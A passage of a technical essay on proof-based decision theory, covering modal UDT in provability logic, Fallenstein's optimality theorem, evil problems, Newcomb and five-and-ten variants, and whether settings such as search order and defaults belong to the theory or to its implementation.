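PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which is false only in row 0, so a PA+1 agent ignores that row. All its searches succeed in rows 0 and 1, because row 0 has no earlier row and row 1's only earlier row is ignored. Similarly, a PA+2 agent ignores rows 0 and 1, and so on.

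In the problem where action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it isn't, a PA agent loses if the designer lists action 1 first. A PA+1 agent wins in both orders:

| Row | Winning action | Action 1 listed first | Action 2 listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | takes 1, loses | takes 2, wins |
| 1 | 1 | takes 1, wins | takes 2, loses |
| 2 and later | 1 | takes 1, wins | takes 1, wins |

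With action 1 listed first, the loss in row 0 no longer counts against "action 1 → win", so the agent stays with action 1. With action 2 listed first, the loss in row 1 rules out "action 2 → win", and the agent moves on to action 1.

The extra axiom has to be true. By Gödel's theorem, PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent* is consistent, but an agent that used it would consider only row 0. It would take action 2 in either order and lose.

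### Problems where only the action counts

Fallenstein's theorem is about provably extensional problems, in which the payoff provably depends only on the action taken, not on how the agent chose it. One example is a world that runs the agent and uses the number it returns. The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is another. The consistency problem above also qualifies, because the agent has no influence on whether PA is consistent.

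In such a problem, every action has one true payoff, which is what a program would get by simply returning that action. No agent can do better than the best of these payoffs. By the theorem, every provably extensional problem has a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best payoff when it searches in PA+φ. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version for searches of limited length, during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

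For the proof, let φ be a list of the true payoffs. Suppose these are 5 for a program that just returns 1 and 10 for a program that just returns 2.

1. If the agent takes action 2, it does the same as the program that just returns 2, so it gets the same payoff. By φ, that payoff is 10. PA+φ therefore proves "action 2 yields 10".
2. So the agent's search stops at 10, if it hasn't stopped earlier.
3. Suppose it stopped earlier, at a higher payoff. PA+φ proves only true statements, so the agent would really get that higher payoff, which no agent can.
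4. The agent therefore gets 10.

At least one search always succeeds, so the agent never reaches its default. The order of the actions affects its choice only when two or more tie for the best payoff.

The outcome order matters as much as before. Replacing "higher" with "lower" in the proof shows that a worst-first agent is certain to get the *worst* payoff any action offers. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for an alternative to best-first search, a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

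### How much the agent has to know

Giving the agent a list of the true payoffs looks like cheating, because the designer has then written down the answer. Two later improvements make the theorem more convincing.

On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision procedure that provability logic can describe, as long as modal UDT's own proof system can prove what the rival does and gets. Paul Christiano suggested this comparison, and Fallenstein wrote out the proof. If PA+φ proves that a rival takes action 2 and gets 10, the agent can use the rival in step 1 instead of the program that just returns 2. This doesn't require a proof of what the other actions would yield.

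The condition about proving what the rival gets matters here. In the consistency problem, PA+1 can prove that a program that always returns 1 wins, but PA can't, so a PA agent can lose to that program.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the designer needs only consistency axioms. The statement that an action has a certain payoff translates into a formula without variables. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) explains that every such formula in GL is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, built with "and", "or" and "not".

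In a level table, ⊥ is false in every row, □⊥ is true only in row 0, and □□⊥ is true only in rows 0 and 1. None of these formulas becomes true again once it is false, so any finite combination of them keeps the same value from some row onward. If the designer chooses n at least as large as that row's number, PA+n rules out every earlier row and can prove that value.

The designer can find such an n without solving the problem. Once the designer has removed any self-reference from the world's formulas, the maximum nesting depth of □ in them is a safe value for n. In the consistency problem, the world's formulas use □ only in □⊥, which has depth 1, so PA+1 is enough.

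### Evil problems

No single n is large enough for every provably extensional problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone gave the argument in words, and Fallenstein formalized it in provability logic.

Any agent can be the victim of what Fallenstein calls an "evil" problem. The world computes what the victim would do in this same problem and compares that with the actual agent's action. If the actions differ, the actual agent gets the best payoff, say 10. If they match, it gets 5. The victim always matches itself, so it gets 5, while a program that just returns the other action gets 10. These problems are still provably extensional, because the victim's action is fixed and every agent that takes a given action gets the same payoff.

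Suppose the victim is modal UDT with PA, two actions, and action 1 listed first:

| Row | Victim takes | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 and later | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The payoffs stop changing at row 2, so an agent that searches in PA+2 takes action 2 and gets 10, whichever action its designer lists first. PA+1 is slightly too weak, so a PA+1 agent gets 10 if action 1 comes first but only 5 if action 2 comes first.

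The PA+2 agent has its own evil problem, in which the payoffs don't settle until row 4. Each time the designer strengthens the agent, a new evil problem requires an even stronger system.

It isn't obvious how much this should count against an agent. One commenter objected that problems of this kind depend on a calculation slightly too hard for the victim. The rival does better because it knows something the victim doesn't, not because it chooses more wisely, and a victim that learned the rival's choice could do equally well. Christiano's version of the theorem allows for this by comparing the agent only with rivals whose results the agent can prove.

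The commenter also suggested that an agent could escape by choosing at random, if the world can't observe the random choice. But drnickbone's original argument covered this. The world can offer N actions and reward the one the victim is least likely to take, which the victim takes with probability at most 1/N.

According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the theorem is about whether *another* agent would have done better, but people seem to care about whether *this* agent would have done better by acting differently. Evil problems look less damaging by that second standard, because the victim of an evil problem would still have matched itself and received 5 if it had acted differently. Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran discussed both questions and chose the first because it seemed easier.

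### Worlds that pay for a proof

LaVictoire pointed out that the theorem covers only problems that are "truly one-player", where the world runs the agent but never searches for proofs about it. A world that searches for proofs can treat two agents differently even if they take the same action, as the proof-based predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

LaVictoire and Herreshoff constructed two very simple worlds of this kind. The agent has two actions, a and b:

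- World A pays if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- World B pays if and only if PA proves that the agent does not take a, and therefore takes b.

A program that always returns a wins in World A, and one that always returns b wins in World B. But no agent that learns about the world only by searching for proofs can win in both.

The proof needs only row 0 of the level table. Every search succeeds there, whatever statement the agent is looking for, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart and takes the same action in both. To win in World A, it has to take a in every row, because otherwise PA can't prove that it takes a. To win in World B, it has to take b in every row, so it can't win in both.

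For modal UDT, the action order determines which world it wins. With a listed first:

| Row | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes a, wins | takes a, wins |
| 1 | takes a, wins | takes a, loses |
| 2 and later | takes a, wins | takes b, loses |

In World B, the agent takes b but gets nothing, because rows 0 and 1 prevent PA from proving that it takes b. If the designer lists b first, the agent wins in World B and loses in World A.

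Giving the agent a stronger proof system doesn't help, because every search still succeeds in row 0. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a forum post about agents of this type, suggested strengthening the worlds instead. If both worlds used PA+100, LaVictoire's proof would no longer apply. The commenter thought an agent could then win in both worlds by taking one action if its search succeeds and the other if the search fails. With N actions and one such world for each, the commenter expected PA+(N−1) to be enough.

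That seems to be wrong, at least for agents that learn about the world only by proving things about its payoffs. If both worlds use PA+100, they ignore rows 0 to 99, so both pay in every row up to row 100. The agent's searches therefore give the same results in both worlds, and it takes the same action in row 100. But PA+100 doesn't ignore row 100, so to win in both worlds the agent would have to take action a in that row in one world and action b in the other. The same argument works for any number in place of 100.

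Barasz and colleagues also met several obstacles when they looked for an optimal agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They compare these obstacles with older results by Anderlini and Canning on games between programs that can read each other's source code, where no program is optimal either.

### Newcomb's problem with a stronger agent

The predictor that fills the opaque box only if PA proves one-boxing is another world that asks for a proof. A PA agent takes its default there if one-boxing comes first in its search, and one-boxes for nothing if two-boxing comes first. If the agent searches in PA+1 and the predictor still uses PA, the table becomes:

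| Row | One-boxing listed first | Two-boxing listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxes, gets 1,000,000 | two-boxes, gets 1,001,000 |
| 1 | one-boxes, gets 1,000,000 | two-boxes, gets 1,000 |
| 2 | two-boxes, gets 1,001,000 | one-boxes, gets 0 |
| 3 | two-boxes, gets 1,000 | two-boxes, gets 1,000 |
| 4 | one-boxes, gets 0 | two-boxes, gets 1,000 |
| 5 and later | default, gets 1,000 or 0 | two-boxes, gets 1,000 |

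When one-boxing is listed first, the extra axiom only delays the default action by one row. Each action still pays two different amounts across the relevant rows, so the agent can't prove a payoff for either.

With two-boxing listed first, the agent now earns 1,000. Two-boxing pays 1,001,000 only in row 0, and the PA+1 agent ignores that row. It can therefore prove that two-boxing yields 1,000, which it prefers to the 0 it can prove for one-boxing. Using PA+2 or higher changes neither result.

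No true axiom would get modal UDT the 1,000,000. The predictor fills the box only if the agent one-boxes in every row. If it did, "Two-boxing yields 1,001,000" would be true in every row because the agent never two-boxes. The agent would then find a proof of this statement before it looked for a proof of 1,000,000, so it would two-box.

### Moving to a stronger system after each failure

A designer who doesn't know how strong the proof system should be could let the agent strengthen it during the search. The "escalating" version of modal UDT uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. In the ordinary version, a later search can't use the fact that the earlier ones failed, because PA can't prove that a search in PA has failed. In the escalating version, each search takes the previous system's consistency as an axiom.

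This does help with the PA predictor. A level table shows that the escalating agent two-boxes and gets 1,000 in either order, without ever reaching its default. With one-boxing listed first, it two-boxes from row 7 on. By the time it looks for a proof that two-boxing yields 1,000, its system is strong enough to rule out the rows in which two-boxing yielded more.

LaVictoire conjectured that escalating agents would do well against a predictor with an even stronger proof system. Suppose the agent makes fewer than 100 searches, the predictor uses PA+100, and the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and the predictor's conclusions. The conjecture was that PA+100 would always prove which action the agent takes, and that the agent would take the best action available to an agent that the predictor predicts correctly. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to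 each part.

In the counterexample to the part about prediction, action β always yields 5, and action α yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and 0 otherwise. The agent can't find a proof that α yields 10. If it did, it would take α, but α yields 10 only if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, so PA+100 would have proved something false. The agent therefore takes β and gets 5.

However, PA+100 can't prove this. If the designer lists α first, the agent takes α in every row up to row 101 and switches to β only in row 102. A predictor that used PA+102 would exclude all the earlier rows, but changing the predictor also changes the world, and the agent would then not switch until row 104. The post suggests a predictor whose axioms include every true statement that all whole numbers have some property a computer can check. For every proof search that fails, these axioms would include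 the statement that no number encodes the proof, but no computer program could list them all.

The other counterexample reverses the payoffs for α. Action β still yields 5, but α now yields 10 *unless* PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, in which case α yields 0. A program that always returns α gets 10. The escalating agent fails to prove that α yields 10, because such a proof would amount to showing that PA+100 is consistent, and the agent is still using a much weaker system at that stage. It takes β and gets 5, which is less than the constant program gets, even though this time PA+100 does prove what the agent does.

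Apart from using PA+100 instead of PA, this is Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem, where a good action looks bad. An agent that uses PA+101 from its first search gets 10 if its designer lists α first. If the designer lists β first, the agent takes β in every row up to row 101. PA+100 can still prove β when the agent tries α in row 102, so α yields 0, and the agent goes back to β and gets 5.

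## Judging whether a choice is decision theory or implementation

A decision theory is supposed to identify the best action, yet that agent's payoff depends on which action comes first in a list. Someone reviewing the agent therefore needs to know whether the list is part of the theory or only part of the code. Three tests help:

- The swap test: renumber the actions, reorder the search or swap the default, then recalculate. Does the agent still take the same action?
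- The optimality test: is there a stated class of problems in which an agent needs this setting to be sure of the best available payoff?
- The derivation test: can the designer work out the setting from the utilities and the world program alone?

The swap test has to cover the other programs in the world as well as the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT takes the 10 in either action order, but a program that searches for a PA proof that it does so succeeds in only one order. If the payoff depended on that program, a swap that looks harmless would change the payoff.

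The optimality test needs a stated class of problems because a problem can penalize any feature of an agent, including the programming language it is written in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. It is fair to penalize agents for walking east, since they can walk in another direction, but not for running on a particular type of processor. Provably extensional problems are fair in this sense, because the search order and the default can affect the payoff only by changing the action.

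The derivation test is too easy to pass if the designer can solve the problem first, for example by reading the best default off the level table. The designer should therefore be able to state the rule for choosing the setting before seeing the problem.

### Applying the tests

Reversing the order in which the agent searches outcomes halves its payoff in the five-and-ten problem. When PA can prove what each action pays, the agent must search from the best outcome to the worst to choose optimally, and the designer can determine that order from the utilities.

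The action order only breaks ties in those worlds. But in the problem that depends on PA's consistency, the order determines whether the agent wins, and no order chosen in advance is right for every version of that problem.

A proof-length limit changes the agent's action if it is too short for the agent to find the genuine proofs. Optimality requires only that the limit be long enough, but the designer can't in general calculate how long that is. Choosing the proof system is easier, because on a provably extensional problem the designer can tell from the world's formulas how many consistency axioms are enough.

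Without the chicken rule, an agent with badly chosen first guesses takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen's later theorem requires the rule in simple worlds where payoffs have no upper limit. When there is a best payoff, best-first search can replace the rule. The rule is the same in every world, so the designer only has to derive the order of the checks.

The default action matters if every search fails or if other programs reason about the agent. Optimality on provably extensional problems does not determine which default to choose, because an agent with a strong enough proof system never reaches the default on those problems.

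| Setting | Can a change alter the action? | Does optimality require it? | Can the designer derive it in advance? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome order | yes, even in five-and-ten | yes, if PA can prove each action's payoff | yes, from the utilities | theory |
| Action order | yes, but only between ties if PA can prove each payoff | no | no | implementation |
| Proof-length limit | yes, if it is too short | only that it is long enough | not in general | implementation |
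| Chicken rule | yes, if the search isn't best-first | yes, if payoffs have no maximum | yes, apart from the order of the checks | theory, though best-first search can replace it |
| Default | yes, if every search fails or other programs reason about the agent | no | no | implementation for a single agent, unsettled for several |

A setting classed as "implementation" can still be harmful. A reviewer should worry most about a setting that changes the payoff even though the theory gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

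### Best-first search as part of the theory

The best argument for counting best-first search as theory is that no other order is safe. Suppose a modal UDT agent searches for a payoff of 5 before a payoff of 10, in a world where one action pays 5 and every other action pays 10. PA proves that the first of these actions yields 5, so the search stops at 5 or earlier. If PA is sound, the agent gets the payoff at which its search stops. This world pays only 5 or 10, so the agent gets 5. The same argument works whenever a lower payoff comes before a higher one.

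The outcome order is also the only part of modal UDT's code that specifies the agent's preferences. It is hard to call worst-first search an implementation error, because with a strong enough proof system it reliably gets the worst payoff on provably extensional problems. Best-first search would get the same outcome for a designer with the opposite preferences.

One reply is that the argument applies only to worlds where the payoff depends on the action alone and PA can prove that it does. Benson-Tilsen concedes that an agent in such a world could evaluate its actions without reasoning about itself. The argument therefore proves that best-first search is necessary only in the worlds where an agent that reasons about itself is least needed.

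Outside those worlds, an agent can search in the right order and still do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent can simulate the human, so it writes 1, which is the best reply to 9. No other outcome order would improve on it, but the human gets $9 and the agent only $1 because the agent is better at predicting.

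People also disagree about what counts as doing well. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares developed. An agent that follows it refuses to pay blackmailers, because agents that refuse are less likely to be threatened. But once a threat has arrived, paying gives the better outcome, and Schwarz calls it insane to accept ruin instead of paying $1. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, so a reviewer who applies the optimality test has to say how to measure success as well as which problems count.

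These replies limit what best-first search can achieve, but they don't make the outcome order arbitrary. An agent of this type needs that order if it is meant to maximise its payoff.

### Defaults and limits as outside the theory

In 2011, Slepnev claimed only that the agent returns the action its formal system proves optimal, if there is one. Soares and Fallenstein accept a similar restriction and point out that the proofs may also be missing in worlds that involve chance. On this view, the theory doesn't cover cases where no action can be proved optimal, so the program's default action in those cases can't count against it. Nor can a proof-length limit, which is a practical substitute for the oracle.

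This is a reasonable defence of the 2011 agent, which gives up when it lacks a proof. The defence works less well for modal UDT, which can fail without reaching its default action. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs, the agent that lists two-boxing first finds a usable theorem, acts on it and gets nothing. The theory did recommend an action in this case, because the agent had a proof to act on.

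The defence also wrongly assumes that a default matters only when the agent uses it. DUPOC and CUPOD differ in which action is the default. Neither uses its default against its own copy, yet two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. If several agents can read each other's code, we can't predict what they will do from a theory that leaves out the default. The theory also has to include the limit on the proof search, since a very short limit reverses both outcomes.

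So the defence holds for a single agent, but it gives the designer no advice in the cases where a default is needed. For several agents, it leaves out part of the problem.

### The case against provable implication

A more damaging view is that these settings matter because "PA proves that action a implies payoff u" is the wrong account of what would happen if the agent took action a. What would happen shouldn't depend on the order of a list, but when proof-based UDT looks for the best option of a program that always returns "Low", it picks Med or High depending on which comes first.

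Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a procedure has to be before such a question makes sense, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. They also give a case where an impossible supposition does seem to have right and wrong answers. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve (P = NP), much of the encryption on the Internet would fail. That conditional would still seem correct after someone proved that P and NP are different, even though every statement would then follow logically from P = NP.

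Dependence on the search order is fairly weak evidence for this view, because a stronger proof system removes that dependence in provably extensional problems, except when choosing between tied actions. Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem is better evidence, because modal UDT in PA fails to take the better action there in either search order.

The best reply is that nobody has a complete alternative. One candidate represents the agent's algorithm as a single node in a diagram. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action and traces the effects. Someone first has to draw the diagram, which means finding every copy of the algorithm, including copies in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, the diagram also needs a node for the randomness. Soares and Fallenstein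 know of no general method for drawing such diagrams, whereas a proof search finds the connections without a diagram.

Functional decision theory also leaves this step open. It evaluates an action by supposing that the decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, returns that action. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under a supposition that is mathematically false, and raises three difficulties:

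- Mathematicians reason from false suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. By that standard, two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty and would also fill it with a million.
- The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Its revised beliefs then no longer obey the laws of probability.
- The supposition is about a function, not about one event at one time. It is unclear whether the agent may assume that the function's answers to other problems stay the same.

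The objection about proof by contradiction is the problem of spurious counterfactuals again. Proof-based agents can address it, at least for their own actions, with the chicken rule or best-first search. Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true of some agent. That helps an agent that is unsure what kind it is, but one that can read its own code and work out what the code does could still refute the supposition.

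The question remains open. The wiki entry *5-and-10*, which Mateusz Bagiński last edited in March 2026, still presents the problem as how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### What the authors later concluded

LaVictoire came to think the evidence was against any deeply useful form of optimality for agents in modal combat, the contests between programs that reason about each other in provability logic. LaVictoire and Herreshoff had already found two simple worlds such that no agent of this kind can win in both. If no agent is best on a class of problems, the optimality test can't settle what an agent's default or search order should be.

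Slepnev remained pleased with modal UDT, calling it "a local peak in the space of ideas", but thought the idea went no further. One reason was that our world looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules, than like a formula of provability logic. Slepnev also thought modal UDT suited only a single player, and advised giving up the hope that a good theory for one player would automatically yield game theory.

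Both turned towards logical uncertainty. A logically uncertain agent can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program returns. Most theories of rational choice exclude this possibility. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that these theories assume an agent facing a decision can carry out every relevant computation.

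### Arbitrary settings under logical uncertainty

Replacing proofs with probabilities removes the list of actions and the default action, but it introduces other settings. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) describes an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the policy to determine how to act on the later beliefs.

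The agent also explores by occasionally picking a policy at random. This solves the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that wrongly believed the 10 was worth less than the 5 would sometimes take the 10 anyway and learn its actual value. Exploration works much like the chicken rule, by making the agent take actions it would otherwise reject.

It fails in the Troll Bridge problem. Staying put yields 5 and crossing a bridge yields 10, but if the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields 0. It then crosses only when it explores, so crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields 0, and it stays put. As in Fallenstein's variant of five-and-ten, the agent tries the good action only in circumstances that make that action bad. Demski had not checked this proof in detail,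 and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

The designer must also decide how long the agent thinks before it fixes its policy. In counterfactual mugging, another standard puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent would want to be one that pays. A variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that takes a long time to compute. If the agent fixes its policy before it has worked out the fact, it pays. If it thinks for too long first, it learns that it is on the losing side and refuses. If it thinks too briefly, its beliefs about everything else are poor.

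abramdemski admits that policy selection gives no guidance on this choice. The thinking time resembles a proof-length limit, because the right value depends on the world. When a predictor is involved, for example, the agent has to fix its policy early enough for the predictor to work out what the policy is.

In a later comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage of the inductor decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that extra stages leave in place the trade-off between learning too little before deciding and learning too much. A designer could solve this in general only by already knowing what the agent should learn first. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside.

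The set of policies is another choice. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies about a small number of key beliefs, but leaves unclear what would make such a set sensible. Without policies, the agent may not endorse its own decisions. For example, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent that hasn't yet worked out some fact knows it will take the 10 either way, but might want to commit to taking the 5.

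An agent's starting beliefs can also determine its action, as a default did. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a green or a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it considers one choice at a time, it takes red when it thinks the chance of choosing green the other time is less than one in three. Choosing both actions together avoids this problem, but Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to plan its response to every situation in advance.

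They also describe a possible better answer, using a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. The agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. The problem determines how much the agent should learn before it decides, so this setting would pass the derivation test.

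Nobody has yet extended this to logical uncertainty. An agent's beliefs about mathematics change as it thinks, even if it sees nothing new, so it is unclear what should count as an observation. Demski and colleagues consider judgements based on its earliest beliefs "basically arbitrary", so those beliefs don't help either. In 2023, Soto and Demski proposed a version of UDT for such agents, which the 2025 paper calls "not a very good one". The paper lists further conditions on the agent's beliefs that might be enough for a better version, but these are only conjectures.
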